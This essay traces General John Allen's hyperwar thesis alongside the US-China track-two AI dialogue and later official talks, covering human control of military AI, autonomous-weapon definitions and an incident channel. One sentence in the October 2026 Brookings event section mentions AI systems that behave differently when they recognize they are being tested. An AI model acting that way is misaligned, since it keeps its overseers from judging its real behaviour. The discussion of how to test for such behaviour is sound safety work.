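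Allen explained the military side in interviews about the book. In the Brookings Institution's *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* (2020), recorded in July, he called hyperwar a concept that "we're going to have to face". He defined it as war so fast that having a human in the decision loop puts that side at a disadvantage. He would keep a human commander, but the military would pick out suitable officers early in their careers and train them to be comfortable with quick decisions and with courses of action that AI proposed. An officer trained to accept a machine's advice quickly would be in the loop but might seldom overrule it, and the December essay leaves open whether that would count as "appropriate" oversight.

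In the same interview, Allen said that he had always sought cooperation with China, but that the United States could not let Beijing "dictate the technology" of AI.

On August 10 he made both arguments within an hour, in the Brookings Institution's *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He repeated that the faster side will typically prevail, and said that hyperwar was a theory gaining support. He also warned that a country is vulnerable when its technology outruns its people's capacity to understand it. The moderator read out a line from the book saying that the nature of war itself may change for the first time as human control diminishes. Answering a question from the audience, Allen said that democracies had to begin some kind of conversation with China, Russia and others about voluntary limits on AI, like past arms control agreements. He said he could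 "envisage a day" when Americans and Chinese would sit down to discuss this. He had already discussed it with Chinese participants in Munich six months earlier, so he was probably thinking of talks between governments, or keeping to the confidentiality rule.

Allen made these remarks, which describe speed as the key to victory, after two sessions of the talks and four months before the essay. If he changed his mind about hyperwar in 2020, he did so between August and December and did not announce it.

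His view of human control was also fairly steady, so on this point the essay breaks less with the hyperwar writing than its tone suggests. In August he said that no algorithm was anywhere near able to judge whether force was necessary, who was a combatant and how much force was enough. Until one could, he said, the United States would keep a person in lethal decisions, a constraint many of its opponents would not worry about. The December essay likewise ties oversight particularly to the weapons' technical limitations. In neither statement does he say that a person must decide even if the machines become good enough.

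### Objections to the talks

Some critics think such talks include the wrong people. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, write that most participants in recent track-two dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, with few scientists or people from industry. They want the talks to continue with engineers added. Sun's criticism carries some weight because he belongs to the Tsinghua team. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 members, only one of whom is listed as the head of a technical laboratory. A few others preferred not to be named, and the list dates from more than three years after the essays. Lawyers and retired officers are well suited to discussing forbidden targets, but they are less able to judge whether a test could detect corrupted data or whether an explanation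 produced by a weapon is accurate.

More engineers would increase a different risk, the leak of sensitive knowledge. In the memos on failure, for example, a country might reveal a particular weakness in its systems, which Guest and Williams warn would tell its rival where to attack. A memo could avoid this by describing general ways that machine learning fails, which researchers already publish, without saying which weapons have the problem. It is less clear whether revealing a country's progress would speed up a race. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, and another in which it does so only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of getting a new technology first. People who believe in hyperwar tend to think that small leads matter a lot, so they have more reason than others to be careful about what they tell a rival.

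Brookings has also drawn criticism for its Chinese connections. Funabashi (2019) noted in *The Think-Tank Dilemma* that it was under scrutiny for six-figure donations from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Funabashi wrote this nine months before the first session of the talks, whose named sponsors were Berggruen and Minderoo. The donations justify asking who pays for a think tank's work on China, but they are not evidence that Chinese money shaped the talks.

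The most basic objection is that the participants could not bind their governments. Allen accepted this, writing that the shared understandings were the experts' and not necessarily the two states'. Defenders reply that official talks may not bind anyone either. The two governments' Geneva meeting of May 2024 ended without decisions or a joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute argued on the same site that the two governments' preferences on AI were so far apart that talks led by non-governmental organizations would do more for security. Xiao argues more modestly that scholars can research a subject before governments are ready to discuss it.

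Xiao's case is more convincing because it does not require experts to achieve what governments cannot. It still depends on officials using the research later, and the 2020 essay contains no plan for this, only Allen's hope that officials in both capitals would "over time" find practical ways to manage the risks.

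## Allen and the talks after 2020

On December 16, 2021, almost a year after his essay on avoiding an arms race, Allen spoke about hyperwar again, addressing a Pentagon audience with Husain. Allen was still president of Brookings, which was continuing its talks with Tsinghua.

### Allen's return to hyperwar

The Pentagon's SMA program, which hosted the session, published a summary of it (SMA 2021). Allen said that moving quickly through the OODA loop should be critical to American strategy, and the summary urges the United States to adopt the new technologies early to gain a speed advantage. It grants that automated weapons pose a moral dilemma, but warns that America's adversaries are already investing heavily in them. If the United States fell behind, it would decide and adapt more slowly, hit targets less accurately and be easier to surprise.

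These are the disadvantages of being the only side without the weapons. That side gets zero in both versions of the two-state example, so we can't tell from the warning whether Allen thought mutual restraint could last. The point about adversaries' spending suggests a low *p*, the probability that a rival will hold back, and a low *p* is a reason to automate in either version. Someone who thought *p* was low could still want talks to raise it.

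Another passage is harder to reconcile with the essay. According to SMA, Allen predicted that American speed would force opponents "to close their OODA loop to zero, leading to a moral collapse". Closing the loop to zero means taking people out of it. Allen therefore seems to have counted it as an advantage that American automation would push rivals to automate too, the kind of reaction the essay had warned about. "Moral" probably refers, as it did for John Boyd, to the trust and will that hold a force together. The prediction is still puzzling, because by Allen's own theory an army with a near-instant loop would be formidable. The summary is not a transcript, and it may garble a more familiar claim, that a faster force can outpace its enemy until the enemy's decision-making breaks down.

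The National Defense University posted the same summary as Allen and Husain's *AI Will Change War* (2021), with an introduction saying that America needs "safer, more explainable AI systems" to keep its competitive edge. The American and Chinese teams had also asked for explainable AI, but to prevent accidents. The two aims are compatible, since officers who know when a system fails can rely on it sooner where it works. Support for safer AI is therefore weak evidence that someone wants militaries to slow down.

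The date of the session matters more than the wording of the summary. If Allen gave up the hyperwar argument for diplomacy in 2020, he was making it again within a year, while the institution he led was still pursuing diplomacy.

Allen's other work in 2021 also pointed toward competition. In *Future War and the Defence of Europe*, he, Lindley-French and the retired US general Ben Hodges called for a European force built around new technology.

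By late 2024 Allen was working with the GLOBSEC US Foundation, and on December 5 he opened a discussion in Washington about the war in Ukraine. The foundation described a Ukrainian system that sends information from drones to a weapon, which fires and moves away before the Russians can respond. It said no people take part in "the transfer or processing of that data" and called this "hyper-warfare". This use of the word is looser than the 2017 definition, because an officer may still decide whether to fire, even though software does most of the observing and some of the orienting. The foundation asked whether such warfare was "a good or disconcerting development" but did not answer.

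Three days earlier, the foundation's GeoTech Center, which Allen now directs, had held a dinner on technology policy for the incoming Trump administration. The takeaways that GLOBSEC published call for a technological edge over China, Russia and Iran and for faster defense contracts, and they list slow legal review as an obstacle to fielding new technology. They also call for global standards on AI safety and ethics, to be developed by the United States with democratic allies, partly to counter misuse by authoritarian governments. They do not propose discussing the standards with Beijing, although Biden and Xi had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons about two weeks before. The document does not name Allen, so it is better evidence of his institution's priorities than of his own.

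Allen gave his own views in Ukrinform's interview *U.S. General*, after Ukraine's drone attack on four Russian airfields in June 2025. He admired how Ukrainians "fight from the cloud", using AI to manage huge amounts of data and direct precise fire, and thought other armies should copy much of it. He said the theory of hyperwar was becoming reality as conflicts accelerated. His evidence was about pace, so it supports the 2018 description of hyperwar better than the 2017 one. The published interview does not discuss how much Ukrainian officers decide themselves, or any agreement to limit such weapons.

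On March 17, 2026, Allen was a guest on Summation, a podcast formerly called World of DaaS. According to the description of the episode, *Retired 4-star General John Allen on Iran, AI hyperwar, and Taiwan's future*, the war in Ukraine is bringing autonomous weapons sooner than any defense department predicted. In 2020 Allen had wanted the United States and China to agree on norms while most of the weapons were immature. If the description is right, that opportunity is disappearing faster than he could have expected.

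The other is the idea that China's "one-child military" could deter it from invading Taiwan, presumably because Chinese families would find it so hard to lose an only child. Automation would weaken this deterrent. Allen and Husain had written that leaders may find a war easier to justify when few of their own soldiers will die. If China could send drones first, its leaders would have less reason to fear how parents would react. This gives the United States a reason to want limits on such weapons as well as a reason to build its own.

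### What the talks produced

The dialogue continued after Allen left Brookings in June 2022. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, by Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's undersecretary for policy until 2023, set out the areas of agreement. Two of them, on international law and on appropriate human oversight or control, were nearly the same as points Allen had reported in December 2020. The new ones were that humans must control and take responsibility for the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the teams needed a shared glossary.

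The nuclear point is much more exact than "appropriate oversight" because it specifies which decision people must make, but it doesn't cover what happens before that decision. Software might identify a missile launch, estimate where the missile will land and recommend a response to a president who has ten minutes to choose. The president would make the final decision but might have no independent way to check the information behind it.

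In the Tsinghua report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao proposes dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identifying the risk at each one and looking for limits both sides could accept. Negotiators might, for instance, allow software to flag a possible launch but require a second, independent sensor to confirm it before anyone recommends a response. In the same report, Qi Haotian argues that human control of the launch decision is not enough, because militaries will use AI at many points in the system. Sun also wants to extend the principle of human control to other weapons that serve as strategic deterrents, and suggests that unofficial talks begin by identifying which ones.

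At their ninth meeting, in Munich on February 18, 2024, the teams discussed the first six terms of the glossary. Three were for kinds of system (weapons in general, unmanned systems and autonomous weapons), and the rest covered lethality, automation and autonomy, and human-machine interaction. Brookings explained that the teams compared definitions that agencies of the two governments had already published, rather than trying to write shared ones. This spared them from inventing a compromise that neither government used.

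The term "autonomous weapons system" shows why this helps. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. In 2018 China gave a UN arms conference a much narrower description of the lethal autonomous weapons China was concerned about. Its list of features included that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that the weapon could learn to do things its makers did not expect.

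A navy might launch a drone that hunts for enemy radars for six hours and attacks any it finds, while an officer on the ship can call it back. The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers this drone, but the Chinese description excludes it because the officer can stop it. If both countries promised to ban "lethal autonomous weapons", China could keep building the drone in good faith, but the United States could accuse it of cheating and would lose confidence in its restraint. Parallel definitions let the negotiators find this problem beforehand and argue about whether the officer's ability to recall the drone should matter, although the definitions do not oblige either navy to give up the drone.

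The two governments also describe human oversight differently. Qi notes that the American directive requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while China says that military AI must remain under human control. If an officer weighs the risks before launching the drone and the enemy then jams the radio link, the officer has exercised judgment but can no longer recall the drone. The Chinese wording, taken literally, would rule out such a weapon, though the American wording could still allow it. Chinese officials might answer that limiting the drone's area and flying time in advance was control enough. The American directive also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. This procedure may be easier for one military to explain to another than a definition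 would be.

By June 2026, after 14 rounds, the two sides had released three reports on terminology and some research reports of their own. In his chapter, Qi is nevertheless pessimistic about what understanding can achieve. He fears that the two countries may "win the race but lose security", and thinks "security dilemma" is too mild a name for their situation. In a security dilemma, each side mainly wants to keep what it has, but Qi believes both countries also want to use AI to change the balance in their own favor. If so, each gains more from automating alone than it would in the assurance game, and clearer information about the rival's intentions may not be enough to make either hold back.

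### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Official talks began late and soon stalled. Biden and Xi endorsed a government dialogue on AI in November 2023, and their officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The agreement on nuclear weapons followed in November 2024. Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, and according to Sun, both sides said they would keep working together on AI. They did not agree to open a new government dialogue until May 2026.

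Economic officials have largely run the new official track. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed what Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, described as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the incident channel and hold another round of talks in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

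The channel resembles the confidence-building measures that Allen recommended, but the governments have left its most important details open. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If one country expects a call about any AI system that breaks into a foreign network and the other reports only deliberate attacks, the lack of a call could increase suspicion.

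Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the principle of human control well beyond nuclear weapons, but how far depends on Bessent's wording, which varied. He first referred to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

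The last version would allow hyperwar. A general could order an attack on a fleet and leave every later decision to software, which is the role Allen and Husain described for people in their 2017 account. The first version would rule that out, at least if "involved" means more than being told. Bessent was speaking in an interview, not reading from an agreed text, so his wording doesn't establish which version the two presidents accepted.

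Bessent also said in the interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China, and that competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement. Allen's work combines competition and negotiation in the same way, which looks contradictory, but governments routinely do both. Bessent did not explain what the United States would do if keeping the agreement made its forces slower.

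It is unclear whether the governments held their November round on time. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on November 24, still described it as due that month. In that essay, Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers have to do before they release a system. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Did the unofficial talks influence governments?

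The dates make it tempting to credit the track-two talks with the official ones.

| Date | Unofficial talks | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | First round, in Beijing | |
| November 2023 | | Biden and Xi endorse a dialogue on AI |
| February 2024 | Ninth round, in Munich | |
| April 2024 | Kahl and Hass publish the areas of agreement | |
| May 2024 | | Officials meet in Geneva |
| August 2024 | The teams publish their glossaries | |
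| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi agree on human control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree to open a new dialogue |
| June 2026 | 14 rounds completed | |
| September 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree on an incident channel |

Participants claim some influence. Kahl and Hass wrote that the teams had worked discreetly in part to help "lay a path" for governments to deal with each other directly. The summary of the 2026 Brookings podcast from Geneva says that track-two dialogues play an important role in shaping policy discussions. In the podcast conversation, Edelman was more careful and spoke of informing governments or giving them new ideas "where appropriate". None of the three named an official who had adopted a position because of the talks.

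The nuclear agreement is the best case for the talks having influenced policy. The experts' shared view appeared in print seven months before Biden and Xi endorsed almost the same principle. But the American government did not need the experts to persuade it, because it had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Kahl was in charge of Pentagon policy at the time, so the experts may have gotten the idea from the government. The talks could have mattered more in Beijing, where they might have shown officials that the American position was serious and that China would give up little by accepting it. That is plausible, but showing it would take evidence from Chinese officials.

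The Geneva meeting offers little evidence that the experts influenced their governments. They had met nine times by then, and one of their stated aims was to help prepare for official talks. Yet Hass himself called the official meeting "diplomatically unprepared", and the experts' glossaries came out three months after it, too late to help. The governments may have ignored good advice, or the experts may have had little practical help to offer on agreeing an agenda.

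In 2026 the official agenda moved away from the one in Allen's essay, which was about weapons, their targets and their training data. Hass said on the podcast that the most pressing issues for the governments seemed to be AI's effect on cyber threats and critical infrastructure, and Bessent's channel is for incidents involving AI models. Hotlines also date from the Cold War, so the governments could have thought of a channel for AI incidents without a think tank. Stronger evidence of the dialogue's influence would be an official text that included something distinctive from it, such as the Chinese team's five levels of autonomy or a promise not to corrupt each other's training data. The published terms of the September agreement include neither.

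Other experts make a more competitive case for official talks than Allen does. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported the view of former officials that talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. In this case China faces the danger that Guest and Williams described, because the talks would reveal its weaknesses to Washington.

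Discussion at a Brookings event in October 2026 focused mostly on modest first steps. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited or already public information about incidents. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges, for example on how to test systems that behave differently when they recognize a test, could improve safety without binding either side. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable model and said, "The short answer is no." He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations. In August 2020 Allen had used past arms control agreements as his model for voluntary limits on AI. Lewis's objection applies less to the essay published that December, which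 mostly asks for norms and confidence-building measures.

Chan also stressed that official talks matter because Chinese experts and agencies need a "green light from the top". If he is right, the track-two dialogue may do more good now that the governments are talking, because it can prepare definitions and test proposals for officials who have permission to use them.

### How others describe Allen's part

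Published commentary discusses Allen's two projects but not his shift from one to the other. CISS named him as leader of the American team in Munich in 2020, and Gardels presented Allen's and Fu's essays as a joint effort to prevent AI warfare. Two later accounts of the dialogue, Kahl and Hass's 2024 article and Hass and Edelman's conversation about its seven years, do not mention him. Both explained the work of the talks at the time, so the omission need not be a judgment on him, but it does suggest that the dialogue no longer depended on its first American leader.

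Accounts of hyperwar, in turn, leave out Allen's talks with the Chinese. The National Defense University introduced him in 2021 as the president of Brookings and a former commander in Afghanistan. The 2026 podcast description credits him with co-inventing the term "hyperwar" and mentions *Turning Point*, his AI patents and his work for Microsoft, but not the talks. None of these accounts describes the talks as a change of mind or accuses him of inconsistency.
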